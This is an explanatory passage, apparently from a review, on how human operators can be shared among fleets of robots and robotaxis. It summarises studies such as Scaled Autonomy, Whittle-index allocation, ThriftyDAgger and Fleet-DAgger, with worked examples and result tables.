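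People took 13 seconds on average to respond, which the university says is close to the time needed to evaluate a situation fully. An agent might need roughly that long to take in an unfamiliar scene. If that added 13 seconds to each one-minute request in the hypothetical robotaxi fleet, one agent could support at most 41 cars instead of 50.

#### The urge to step in

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) examined when the same participants intervened. The longer a car stood still, the more likely they were to call for help, whether or not the car needed it (correlation 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary calls were for cars that had stopped to let passengers in or out.

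Messages from the car had an even stronger effect. Participants called for help 92% of the time when the car sent a help request, and held back 94% of the time when it didn't. The border around a car's video normally turned amber after the car had been still for ten seconds. When Bogg and Birrell left the border unchanged, people intervened more often, both for cars that needed help and for cars that didn't. The researchers had expected people to miss more of the stuck cars. The amber border apparently reassured participants that the software had registered the stop.

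When robots share an operator, every unnecessary intervention delays a robot that does need help. Clear status messages prevent some of that delay, but in this experiment the amber border also made people less likely to help cars that were really stuck.

#### Helping several cars at once

*Introducing ROADS* tested one part of the operator's job, helping cars that request it. Up to four simulated cars reached road works at the same moment, and each of 23 participants had two minutes to guide them all through. On a 20-point scale, average workload rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four. With more cars, participants also left each request unattended for longer and left more requests unfinished.

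The way participants gave directions affected their workload about as much as the number of cars did. Workload averaged 6.1 when they chose among paths that the car suggested, 8.0 when they placed waypoints and 9.7 when they drew the path with a mouse. At the normal zoom level, guiding one car took at least three path choices or at least ten drawn paths. Letting software propose the options therefore shortens interaction time, which raises fan-out even if the car drives no better on its own. This works only if the software can still find a good path and lacks only the confidence or legal permission to take it.

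The participants were all aged 18 to 28, had no experience of remote operation, and worked without signal delay. Some asked for a mode that would automatically switch the main view to the most urgent car.

Better displays may also help people keep track of several vehicles. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested touch cues on people monitoring ground vehicles and aircraft. Participants rated their awareness higher with the cues than with a purely visual display, and their workload did not increase.

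#### Much larger numbers

Some companies propose far higher ratios. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), a review of research on remote operation, cites commercial models with one person supervising over 30 vehicles, but argues that signal delay and divided attention make this hard to justify. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that one person supervised more than 100 ground and aerial robots without undue workload. The jobs are presumably quite different, since a swarm's supervisor can give one order to a whole group, while an operator helping a stuck robotaxi has to deal with the situation on that car's street.

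One operator can also support many robots if each rarely needs help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) tested one robot on four tasks, and it needed 21 to 45 seconds of help in runs of 17 to 41 minutes. Ten such robots would keep a shared operator busy 8.5% to 31% of the time, though nobody ran ten together. By simple division, one person could serve 32 to 117 robots, but *Reverse to Advance* notes that these averages put no limit on how many robots call at once or how long they wait.

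### Learning an operator's choices

If people choose well among a few robots but badly among many, software might learn from their choices in small groups and help them choose in larger ones. In *Scaled Autonomy* (2019), Swamy, Reddy and colleagues recorded which of four robots a person chose to control, trained a model to predict those choices, and used it to direct the same person to robots in a group of 12.

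The model gives every robot a score based on its current state, such as its position and health. The higher the score, the more useful it should be for the person to take over. The chance that the person picks robot *i* is

P(i) = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^score over all the robots)

If four robots score 2, 1, 0 and 0, their chances of being chosen are about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. Training adjusts a small neural network until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The software can then score any number of robots and switch the operator to the highest-scoring one.

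When a person chooses which robot to help, Swamy and colleagues' method learns only that this robot needed help more than the others. A simpler method would sort states into those where the person intervened and those where they didn't. But a person can control only one robot at a time, so when they pick the robot that scores 2, the simpler method records that the robot that scores 1 needed no help, even though the person might have wanted to help it next.

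Swamy and colleagues compared the two methods in simulation, with a trained program standing in for the human operator. The robots had to cross three rooms of a video game, avoiding hazards and collecting health packs. Their model learned from choices among four robots. When it then had to choose among 12, it picked the robot that the simulated operator's true preferences favored 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the simpler method and 8% for picking at random.

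#### The study with twelve people

Twelve people, with an average age of 21, then played the same game. Each first controlled a single robot for ten rounds, and the robots learned to imperfectly imitate that person's driving. Next, they each managed four robots and freely chose which one to control. Finally, they each managed 12, sometimes choosing for themselves and sometimes letting the software move them to a new robot every 15 time steps. Half the people started this last stage by choosing for themselves, and the other half started with the software moving them.

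The teams scored significantly higher when the software chose (F(1,184) = 12.96, p < 0.001). Participants also found the job easier and felt more successful.

| Statement, rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) | Choosing for themselves | Software choosing |
|---|---|---|
| It was easy to guide the robots to their goals | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| The same, after seeing the score | 2.7 | 4.2 |
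| I was successful at guiding the robots | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| The same, after seeing the score | 2.9 | 3.3 |

The last difference is not statistically significant, so once people knew their scores, they no longer felt clearly more successful with the software's help. Twelve robots were still hard to manage even with the software, and people's average rating for success stayed below the neutral point of 4.

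Swamy and colleagues first tried highlighting the recommended robot while showing all 12. People in that pilot tended to find the suggestions confusing and preferred the automatic switch. With a highlight, the operator still has to look at every robot and must also consider a recommendation, whereas the switch removes the first part of Olsen and Wood's interaction time.

The models also captured personal habits. One participant preferred to take over near the goal and another near health packs, in each case where the robots that person had trained tended to fail. A company's operators share robots that were not trained by any one operator, so the company would have to decide whose choices to copy.

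A small test with real hardware gave a similar result. One of the researchers drove laps with three small wheeled robots, using a model trained on that researcher's own choices between two robots. The software improved the score over five one-minute trials. This shows that the method can run on real robots, but it provides little evidence of how well it would work for other people.

#### What the model leaves out

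The software copies an operator's mistakes along with their good choices, so at best it matches their judgement in the easier setting of four robots. The method also relies on people wanting the same thing with 12 robots as with four. Crandall and Cummings saw people treat small teams quite differently from large ones, and Bogg and Birrell found that people with three cars called for help too readily. A model trained on four robots might learn some of that habit. Swamy and colleagues suggest repeating the training as the fleet grows, but did not test this.

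Each robot's score depends only on that robot, not on which one the operator has just been helping, so the software may move an operator from a nearly solved problem to one that scores slightly higher. This does little harm in a game where every robot crosses the same rooms. But on city streets, an operator who spent half a minute taking in each new scene and then a minute helping would lose a third of their time to switching.

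A robot's current state may also not predict later problems. *HECTOR* (2026), which describes a system for supervising fleets on longer missions, notes that no universal measure reliably predicts whether a plan will still work once the robot has started it. It criticises many earlier approaches for giving operators few ways to check and change plans during a mission.

### Ranking robots by the value of help

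Copying people makes sense when nobody can say what a good choice is. But if a company knows how likely its robots are to get stuck, and how much an operator improves their chances, it can calculate which robot to help. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) does this by treating the robots as *restless bandits*.

The name comes from slot machines, which are also called one-armed bandits. In the classic problem, a gambler decides which of several machines to play, and the others stay as they are. In the restless version, which the mathematician Peter Whittle described in 1988, the others keep changing too. That fits robots, because a delivery robot that nobody helps may reach its next waypoint, stay where it is or get stuck.

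In Dahiya and colleagues' model, a robot's state is which leg of its route it is on and whether it is stuck. At each time step, the robot may finish the leg, stay put or become stuck, with probabilities that depend on whether an operator is helping. Every step before the robot reaches its goal adds a penalty, which can be higher when it is stuck. The aim is to assign operators to robots so that the total penalty is as low as possible.

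The exact solution requires a decision for every combination of robot states across the fleet. A robot with seven legs to complete can be moving or stuck on each leg, or finished, which makes 15 states. Ten such robots have 15¹⁰ combinations, about 577 billion, and each additional robot multiplies that number by 15.

#### What the Whittle index measures

Whittle's method avoids this by considering each robot separately. Suppose there were a fee for each step of an operator's time. Helping the robot would be worthwhile if the fee were low, but not if it were high enough. The *Whittle index* of a state is the fee at which helping and not helping are equally good, so it measures how valuable an operator's next step is for a robot in that state.

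The software calculates 15 indices for each robot in advance, so for ten robots it calculates 150 indices instead of 577 billion decisions. At each moment, it looks up every robot's current index and sends the operators to the robots with the highest positive values. The existing indices stay the same when a robot joins the fleet or an operator goes on a break.

#### A stuck robot that should wait

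Suppose one operator has two robots, both on the last leg of a delivery. Every minute before a robot arrives costs 1.

Robot A has a wheel stuck in a gap. Each minute of help has a 10% chance of getting it to its destination. Without help, it stays where it is.

Robot B is still moving but is about to enter a crowded crossing. With a minute of help, it will certainly arrive. Alone, it has a 50% chance of arriving in that minute; otherwise it will get stuck and be as hard to free as A.

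To keep totals finite, Dahiya and colleagues' simulations count a cost one step in the future at 99% of its present value. A robot that stays stuck for ever then costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, of which 99 falls after the current minute. A minute of help gives A a 10% chance of avoiding that 99, and it saves B from a 50% chance of incurring it:

index of A = 0.10 × 99 = 9.9

index of B = 0.50 × 99 = 49.5

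(B's calculation treats getting stuck as permanent because, at a fee of 49.5 a minute, freeing it later would not be worth the price.)

The operator should help B first, although A is in the worse state. B then arrives after one minute and A after 11 on average, for a total of 12 minutes. If the operator instead stays with A until it is free, A arrives after ten minutes on average. B has an even chance of arriving after one minute; otherwise it waits for A and then needs ten more minutes, arriving after 20 on average. B's overall average is therefore 10.5 minutes, and the total for the two robots is 20.5.

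#### Results

Dahiya and colleagues tested the method in a simulated city with up to 25 robots. When a fault left a robot unable to determine how to proceed, an operator could drive it to the next waypoint. For other faults, such as when a robot lost track of its location, the operator had to reset the robot before it could continue.

For up to four robots and two operators, the researchers could compute the best possible policy for comparison. Across 100 test problems, the cost under the Whittle index stayed within about 13% of the optimum. The gap grew with the number of robots per operator, which is when choosing the right robot to help matters most.

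Larger fleets were too complex to solve exactly, so the researchers compared the index with simpler rules. The worst rule was to help only robots that were already stuck, choosing at random if there were too many. A rule that looked one or two steps ahead did better but soon became too slow. With nine robots and three operators, looking two steps ahead took about a minute per decision, while looking up the indices took less than two millionths of a second. Another rule ranked robots by how much they would gain from help now if help were free and always available later. It took about five millionths of a second and performed best after the index, which also accounts for how scarce the operators are.

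These results suggest that it is better for robots to request help before they stop. If robotaxis call only once they are stuck, their agents are following the rule that did worst in the simulations. With earlier calls, an agent can prevent some stops, but the company then has to rank those calls against cars already blocking a lane.

#### When the calculation goes wrong

The method requires the probabilities of success and failure at every point on a robot's route, with and without help. A company with years of records could estimate them for ordinary days, but not for a type of event it has never seen. The simulations gave the software the correct probabilities, so they don't show how much bad estimates would reduce performance.

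A problem has usable indices only if the set of states in which a robot does better alone never shrinks as the fee rises, a condition called indexability. Dahiya and colleagues found that 940 of 1,000 randomly generated problems met this condition when they discounted future costs by 1% a step. They also derived a quick test that proves a problem is indexable, but only 452 of those problems passed it.

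The model also assumes that a stuck robot never recovers by itself. Waymo says its cars resolve most requests before an agent answers, so an index based on this assumption would overstate the value of helping many of those cars.

In the model, all operators are equally skilled and switch between robots without penalty. Adding a switching penalty would be difficult because the value of helping a robot would then depend on which robot the operator had just helped, so the software could no longer calculate each robot's index separately.

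The same separation requires that one robot's progress never affects another's. In the San Francisco blackout, however, some robotaxis blocked others. If robot A in the example were blocking robot B's path, the operator would have to free A first, even though A's index is only a fifth of B's.

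## ThriftyDAgger: setting the call threshold from a budget of human time

Dahiya and colleagues' index requires an estimate of how likely each robot is to get stuck. A robot that is still learning can only roughly estimate how well it is doing. Engineers usually tune its call threshold by hand and then find out how many requests result. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the user instead sets how often robots may request help, and the software calculates the thresholds.

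### Learning from corrections

In imitation learning, a robot copies a person's demonstrations of a task to learn a *policy*, a program that turns sensor readings into movements. Small errors then take the robot into situations the demonstrations never covered, where it makes bigger errors. The DAgger methods (short for "dataset aggregation") have a person correct the robot in the situations it actually reaches, and add the corrections to its training data.

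In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and decides when to take over, which is hard with several robots. In SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, the robot requests help when it predicts that its next movement would differ too much from what the person would do. Hoque and colleagues object that a large difference may be harmless when an arm is moving through empty space, while a small one can ruin a grasp.

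### Novelty and risk

ThriftyDAgger uses two scores instead. The *novelty* score comes from five copies of the policy, each trained on a different random sample of the person's data. The copies output nearly the same movement in familiar situations, but their outputs vary widely in unfamiliar ones, where they have no examples to imitate. The score is the variance of these outputs, averaged over the components of the movement. For example, turns of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 degrees have a variance of 0.4, while turns of −20, −10, 5, 15 and 30 degrees have a variance of 314.

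A familiar situation can still be difficult, such as fitting a ring over a peg. The *risk* score covers these cases:

risk = 1 − Q

Q is a neural network's estimate of the chance that the robot will reach its goal if it continues alone. The network learns from recorded steps. Its training target is 1 at the goal and, at any other step, 0.9999 times its own estimate for the next step. High estimates therefore spread backwards from the goal along the paths that lead to it, while estimates stay low for steps that lead only to failure.

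The robot requests help if either the novelty score or the risk score exceeds its threshold. In practice, the risk score matters only in familiar situations, because in unfamiliar ones the network's estimates are unreliable and high novelty triggers a request anyway.

### From a budget to a threshold

The user sets a budget, the share of time steps at which the robot may request help. For a budget of 1%, the software takes the scores of all the situations the robot has visited and sets each threshold so that 1% of the scores lie above it. It recalculates the thresholds after every attempt at the task.

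Once a person takes over, they keep control until the robot's proposed movements are close to their own and its risk score has fallen below the median of its past scores. That median is much lower than the risk score that triggers a call for help.

For example, suppose a robot's ten past risk scores, in per cent, are 4, 7, 10, 12, 14, 20, 24, 30, 60 and 70. With a 20% budget, two of the ten may trigger a request, so the threshold is 30. If the robot's risk reaches 60, a person takes over and keeps control until the risk falls below the median score, 17. If help both started and ended at 30, a robot whose risk hovered between 29 and 31 would keep switching between human and automatic control.

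### When every score rises

The same ten scores could also be the risks of ten robots at one moment, with two people to help them. If robots really need help when their risk is above 40%, two of them do. If fog then raises every score by 25 points, to 29, 32, 35, 37, 39, 45, 49, 55, 85 and 95, five robots need help.

| | Fixed threshold of 30 | Threshold adapted to the new scores, 55 |
|---|---|---|
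| Robots that request help | 9 | 2 |
| Share of robots (budget 20%) | 90% | 20% |
| Unnecessary requests | 4 | 0 |
| Robots that need help but don't request it | 0 | 3 |

With the fixed threshold, seven robots wait in a queue, some of them unnecessarily. Waymo's confirmation rule had a similar effect in the San Francisco blackout. With the adapted threshold there is no queue, but three robots carry on when they are likely to fail. A manager who monitors only waiting times would miss those likely failures.

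ThriftyDAgger falls between these cases. Its thresholds depend on all past scores, so a sudden change would at first cause many more requests, and the thresholds would then rise as high scores accumulated. If people have time to correct the robot, it also learns from their corrections, which may lower its scores again.

Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be lower at night, when fewer operators are available. In the example, before the fog, halving the budget to 10% raises the threshold from 30 to 60, so a robot with a 60% risk of failure would continue without help. The company would need fewer staff at night only because it accepted more failures.

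### Results in simulation and on a real robot

Hoque and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a ring and fit it over a peg. The robot started with 30 demonstrations and then practised for 10,000 steps with a budget of 1%. They tested each trained policy in 100 attempts without help. They also tested the methods that use corrections in 20 attempts with help.

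| Method | Success alone | Success with help | Takeovers in training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 24% | Not tested | None | None |
| SafeDAgger | 24% | 17 of 20 | 334 | 15% |
| LazyDAgger | 48% | 11 of 20 | 82 | 10% |
| HG-DAgger | 57% | 20 of 20 | 124 | 17% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73% | 20 of 20 | 84 | 42% |

Both scores contributed. Without either novelty or risk, success alone fell to 49%.

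The last column shows that a 1% budget led to a person controlling the robot for 42% of the training steps. The budget counts how often help starts, not how long it lasts, and the average takeover lasted 49 steps. Each score also has its own 1%, so requests can reach nearly 2% of steps. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

burden = number of takeovers × (time lost in switching + length of a takeover)

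If switching takes much longer than helping, limiting the number of takeovers is enough to limit the human's workload. Otherwise, the budget limits the request rate but not the handling time, and the offered load depends on both.

The extra human control may also explain some of ThriftyDAgger's success, since it gave the robot 2.4 times as many corrected steps to learn from as HG-DAgger did. On a second simulated task, stacking blocks, people again controlled the robot for more of the steps under ThriftyDAgger (42%) than under HG-DAgger (29%). The robot trained with ThriftyDAgger then succeeded alone in 52% of attempts, and the one trained with HG-DAgger in 56%.

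In the physical experiment, a da Vinci surgical robot had to thread a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, guided only by camera images. After 25 demonstrations and 1,500 steps of practice, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 12 of 15 attempts, HG-DAgger in 10, and a policy trained only on demonstrations in none. With help, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger both succeeded every time. A difference of two attempts in 15 is too small to show that either is better.

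### One person, three robots and a card game

Ten people aged 18 to 37 then each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. Between requests, they played a memory game that involved matching pairs of cards. A chime sounded when a robot needed help, and they served waiting robots in order of arrival. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead of playing the game. Each method ran for 350 time steps.

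| Method | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Takeovers | Steps of human control | Idle steps per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | No game | 10.6 | 198 | Not reported |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 17.7 | 22.1 | 234 | 38 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 20.9 | 10.0 | 220 | 37 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 33.0 | 7.9 | 179 | 26 |

On average, people completed 80% more robot tasks and found 58% more pairs with ThriftyDAgger than with the next best method. They also reported less frustration than with HG-DAgger or SafeDAgger. Some of the advantage over SafeDAgger may come from SafeDAgger's threshold, which the researchers took from earlier work and which marked about 20% of situations as unsafe.

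Even with ThriftyDAgger, the three robots occupied the person for 179 of the 350 steps, or 51% of the time. Six such robots would take up all of one person's time, and long queues would form well before the number reached six. Each takeover lasted about 23 steps. If one person supported ten robots and was to be busy only half the time, each robot could start a request at no more than about 0.2% of steps.

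### Confident mistakes

Both scores can be low when the robot is wrong. Five copies trained on similar data may all propose a turn of about 10 degrees to the right when the correct turn is to the left. The variance is still 0.4, and if the risk estimate is wrong too, the robot makes no request, so hiring more operators doesn't help.

*CalVLA* (2026) describes the same problem in newer robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Such a robot can miss an object and carry on with high confidence, because copying demonstrations doesn't teach it whether its actions will succeed. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) notes that uncertainty can stay low for most of a failed attempt and spike only briefly near the failure, while a successful attempt can include harmless stretches of high uncertainty. Averaging over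 the whole attempt hides the spike, so the paper's method looks for the highest value in short windows.

### What a false alarm costs

A lower threshold catches more of these spikes but also more of the harmless stretches. Suppose that a fleet attempts 1,000 tasks an hour, that 20 of them would fail without help, and that each request takes an operator two minutes.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
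|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 19 | 14 |
| Failures missed | 1 | 6 |
| False alarms | 98 | 20 |
| Operators busy on average | 3.9 | 1.1 |

The lower threshold catches five more failures an hour and takes 166 more minutes of operators' time, or 33 minutes for each extra failure caught. That may be too much time to spend on a dropped parcel, but it is worth spending on a robot about to roll into traffic. *RESCUE* (2026) similarly evaluates alarms based on how common failures are and what an intervention costs. When the remedy is to stop and reset the robot, the paper calculates a break-even false-alarm rate from ordinary operating records.

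Statistics can also limit false alarms directly. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets the threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs. If conditions stay the same, a new successful run's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. In the example, that limit would still allow 49 false alarms an hour. It also doesn't control how many failures the detector misses.

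### Requests with statistical guarantees

Since ThriftyDAgger, researchers have tried to make robots' estimates of their own uncertainty more reliable. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) updates the estimate during the task. The robot puts an interval around each planned movement. The interval widens when a person's correction falls outside it and narrows by a ninth as much when the correction falls inside, so in the long run it contains the person's preferred movement about 90% of the time. The robot requests help when the interval becomes too wide.

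In one test, a simulated person changed where a robot should put a cup. Under the new method, the share of time the person spent intervening immediately rose from about 20% to 60%. Under EnsembleDAgger, which relies partly on disagreement among copies of the robot's policy, that share stayed near 30%. The new method misses fewer cases where a robot needs help, but if every robot in a fleet met the same change, requests could triple, as they do in a blackout. Zhao and colleagues assume that someone answers every request.

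In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) set the threshold from a maximum failure rate rather than a budget. They try many thresholds on a set of test tasks and keep those with so few failures that the result would be very unlikely if the true failure rate were above the maximum. They then choose the one with the fewest requests. Suppose there are ten candidate thresholds, 100 test tasks and a maximum failure rate of 20%, and the researchers accept a 10% overall chance of approving a bad threshold. Dividing that chance among the ten candidates leaves 1% for each, which allows at most ten failures per candidate. The guarantee therefore favours thresholds that are more cautious than the target, and these usually need more human time.

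In simulated tests with three robot models and four sets of tasks, the method met its target in 11 of the 12 combinations. With one model, requesting help at 49% of decision points raised the average success rate from 62.8% to 72.0%. Requesting help equally often but at random moments raised it to only 65.5%, so the timing of requests mattered.

Across the 12 cases, robots requested help at 14% to 66% of decision points. If each decision takes equal time, one person could support at most about seven robots in the easiest case and one or two in the hardest. In the tests, another trained program supplied the help immediately. The guarantee doesn't cover robots that have to wait in a queue or conditions unlike those in the test tasks. Liu and colleagues recalibrate the threshold whenever new corrections change the robot's behaviour.

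### Shorter and more useful requests

A robot that doesn't understand an instruction may need only a quick answer. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) separate these cases from ones where the robot can't do the task. Their robot predicts the results of several possible movements, and a vision-language model judges which ones fit the instruction. If several fit, the robot asks a question, and if none fit, it requests a takeover. On a task with a real cup, human intervention took up 6% of steps, compared with 10% for HG-DAgger and 16% for EnsembleDAgger. However, the researchers count a question as a single step, and a remote operator who first has to work out what is happening would need longer.

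Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, also consider whether help is likely to work. Their software learns from past interventions to request help when the robot is unlikely to make progress alone and a person can probably help. Twenty people supervised a four-legged Spot robot exploring an outdoor area while they also checked images of objects it had detected. Compared with fixed rules for detecting a stuck or slow robot, the learned method reduced alerts per ten-minute session from 17.0 to 10.7. The share that led to useful interventions rose from 47% to 63%, so most of the eliminated alerts were unhelpful. The robot also explored 14% more ground.

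Other methods enforce a strict limit. *Learning to Trust* (2025) gives a robot a fixed number of requests for help, and it cannot ask again after using them. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a budget with a minimum gap between requests, and the robot asks for help only when its learning stalls or gets worse. A strict limit makes staffing predictable, but a robot that uses its last request on a minor problem cannot get help with a serious one later.

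Jiang and colleagues leave the problem of robots competing for one operator to future work. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study the same problem in software assistants that share one person. An assistant with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because the answer may arrive while it works. They prove that ranking tasks by separate scores does not always give the best order, because the best question to answer next depends on all the others waiting. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, and it cut average costs by 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules in 864 simulated cases. For robots, *Fleet-DAgger* had already combined ThriftyDAgger's two scores into one priority for ranking a fleet.

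## Fleet-DAgger: sharing ten supervisors among a hundred learning robots

Dahiya and colleagues' index ranks robots whose abilities never change. If robots also learn from the help they get, an operator's time is worth more, because correcting one robot can improve all the others. *Fleet-DAgger*, from the University of California, Berkeley, was the first formal study of many people teaching many robots, a problem it named *interactive fleet learning*. All the robots run the same policy, each on its own copy of a task, and can call on a much smaller group of people. As in the other DAgger methods, a person's corrections become training data, but here they improve the whole fleet's policy.

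### Robots, people and resets

The fleet has N robots and M people. A person can help a robot in two ways. If the robot is still working, the person steers it for a while. If it has failed in a way it can't recover from, such as falling over, the person performs a *hard reset*, which takes a fixed number of time steps and returns the robot to a starting position so it can work again. Only steering produces examples the fleet can learn from.

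The *assignment matrix* records which person is helping which robot. It has a row for each robot and a column for each person, with a 1 where that person is helping that robot and a 0 everywhere else. Each row and column can contain at most one 1, so each person helps at most one robot and each robot has at most one helper. The allocation policy fills in a new matrix at every time step.

The aim is to get as much as possible out of the people's time. The researchers measure this as the *return on human effort*:

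return on human effort = (M / N) × R / (1 + H)

R is the total reward all the robots earn during the run, and H is the total time people spend helping, counted as the number of 1s across all the matrices. The 1 in the denominator avoids dividing by zero if nobody helps. Because runs vary by chance, the allocation policy should maximise the average of this ratio. In the experiments, each completed task earned a reward of 1, and H was measured in hundreds of time steps.

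The factor M/N makes the result roughly the reward per robot divided by the helping time per person. Suppose 100 robots complete 800 tasks while ten people spend 40,000 steps helping them. The return is (10/100) × 800 / (1 + 400), or about 0.20. If twenty people shared the same amount of help and the robots completed the same number of tasks, the return would double to 0.40, although the company would be paying twice as many people. Because the formula counts the time people spend helping, not the time they spend on duty, it is a fair way to compare allocation policies for a given team but a poor guide to how large the team should be.

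### Choosing whom to help

At each time step, the Fleet-DAgger software does the following:

1. It gives every robot a priority score, based on the robot's situation and the current policy.
2. It leaves people where they are if they are in the middle of a reset or have not yet steered their robot for a minimum time.
3. It sorts the remaining robots by score.
4. It sends the free people to the robots with the highest scores. Robots with a score of zero get no help, even if someone has nothing to do.

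After the minimum time, a robot returns to the ranking and keeps its supervisor only if its score is still high enough. The minimum stops supervisors from switching back and forth between robots.

Fleet-DAgger is a family of methods, because the software can use any priority score. The paper's own rule is C.U.R., short for constraint, uncertainty and risk. Constraint refers to robots that need a hard reset. Uncertainty is the disagreement between copies of the policy, as in ThriftyDAgger. Risk is the estimated chance that a robot will soon need a hard reset, whereas ThriftyDAgger estimates the chance that the robot will fail to finish its task.

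Suppose one person looks after three walking robots. Robot A has fallen. Robot B has an uncertainty score of 0.08, above the threshold of 0.05. Robot C is in a familiar situation but has a 70% chance of falling, above the threshold of 50%. The study's rules would rank them as follows.

| Rule | Who gets help | Order in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint only | Fallen robots; nobody steers | A |
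| Random | Robots with high random scores | Any |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | Uncertain robots, then fallen ones | B, A |
| Fleet-ThriftyDAgger | Robots with a high combined score for uncertainty and task failure, then fallen ones | Probably B or C, then A |
| C.U.R. | Fallen robots, then uncertain ones, then those at risk | A, B, C |

If a reset takes five steps and steering takes at least five, then under C.U.R. the person resets A in steps 1 to 5, steers B until at least step 10, and then helps C. If C falls in step 3, it moves ahead of B, and B waits until step 11. Under Fleet-EnsembleDAgger, the uncertainty-first rule, the person steers B for at least five steps before resetting A. C gets no help until it falls or becomes uncertain, because that rule ignores risk.

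Strict priority orders like these can leave some robots waiting indefinitely. With ten people, the uncertainty-first rule leaves fallen robots on the ground while ten or more others are uncertain. Under C.U.R., nobody teaches while ten or more robots need a reset.

In Dahiya and colleagues' simulations, the worst rule was to help only robots that were already stuck. Under C.U.R., supervisors also help failed robots first, but they use any spare time to help others before they fail. Resets are also more worthwhile here because each one takes five steps and always works.

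### Why C.U.R. ignores fallen robots at first

For an initial period, C.U.R. gives fallen robots a score of zero, so they stay where they are while people steer some of the others. The researchers reasoned that resetting a robot with a poor policy wastes time, because it will soon fail again.

Fleet-DAgger's results allow a rough estimate of how wasteful early resets would be. In a simulation of walking humanoids, robots that had learned only from recorded demonstrations fell about every 79 steps, while robots trained with C.U.R. fell about every 3,450 steps. A five-step reset therefore led to over 40 times as much walking when the robot had already learned to walk. Early in training, supervisors can make better use of those five steps by steering a robot, which adds five examples to the data that all hundred robots learn from.

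The initial period lasted 1,000 of the 10,000 steps for the humanoids, 250 for a four-legged robot and 2,500 for a robot hand. A company could copy this approach in a warehouse or on a test site, where a fallen robot would only lose time. It couldn't leave delivery robots lying on a pavement or robotaxis stopped in traffic, so a service on public streets would need extra staff at the start, when its robots fail most often and learn most from being steered.

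### A hundred simulated robots

The main experiments had 100 robots and ten supervisors. Each fleet had one of three tasks: keeping a humanoid walking, keeping a four-legged ANYmal robot walking, or turning a cube in a four-fingered hand without dropping it. Each fleet started with a policy trained on 5,000 examples and ran for 10,000 steps, and the results are averages over three runs. The supervisors were programs, not people, and had already learned the tasks by reinforcement learning, or trial and error.

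C.U.R. completed the most tasks and had the highest return on human effort in all three settings, up to 8.8 times as high as under the other rules. It also led to fewer hard resets on the two walking tasks, but more on the hand task. The researchers suggest that the hand task was too hard to master in the time available, so each quick reset gave the hand another chance to drop the cube.

They then froze the policies and ran the robots for another 10,000 steps, with supervisors performing only resets. The table gives the number of completed tasks, with hard resets in brackets.

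| How the fleet had learned | Humanoid | Four-legged robot | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded demonstrations only | 0 (11,925) | 33 (1,134) | 70 (523) |
| Random allocation | 746 (340) | 207 (232) | 7,360 (2,954) |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | 618 (570) | 257 (109) | 3,032 (1,765) |
| Fleet-ThriftyDAgger | Not tested | Not tested | 4,296 (1,398) |
| C.U.R. | 771 (289) | 257 (64) | 6,033 (2,344) |
| The supervisor program itself | 894 (115) | 293 (1) | 21,609 (1,202) |

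These results are less favourable to C.U.R. than those from training. Random allocation used about the same amount of human time, but produced a humanoid policy nearly as good as C.U.R.'s and a hand policy that completed 22% more tasks. Sending help where a fleet most needs it immediately doesn't always teach it the most. Random help may have given the hand more varied examples, though the study didn't test that explanation.

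Resets for humanoids trained only on demonstrations kept an average of six supervisors busy. After training with C.U.R., that average fell to 0.14. For the four-legged robots, it fell from 0.57 to 0.03. For the hands, it rose from 0.26 to 1.2 because the trained hands did far more with the cube and dropped it more often. However, their resets per completed task fell from 7.5 to 0.4. A company whose robots become more productive in this way gets more work from each operator but needs more operators for the same number of robots.

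#### How many supervisors a learning fleet needs

The researchers also tried C.U.R. with 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 supervisors for the same 100 robots. On the walking tasks, the robots completed more tasks with more supervisors, but going from 25 to 50 made almost no difference. Ten supervisors gave the highest return on human effort. The factor M/N in the formula is five times as large for 50 supervisors as for ten, so each step of help from the team of 50 must have produced less than a fifth as much as a step from the team of ten.

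The unskilled humanoids failed so often that resets alone required about six supervisors. With only one, they failed faster than the supervisor could reset them, which left almost no time for teaching, so the robots kept falling. A company that starts with too few operators could have the same problem, because its robots wouldn't improve if the operators spent all their time rescuing them.

The length of each intervention also matters. The researchers varied the minimum steering time from one step to 500 and got the best return with five. With one step, supervisors handed back control too soon. With very long interventions, other robots waited for help, and the examples became less useful because they came from situations the supervisor had reached rather than ones where the robots got into trouble.

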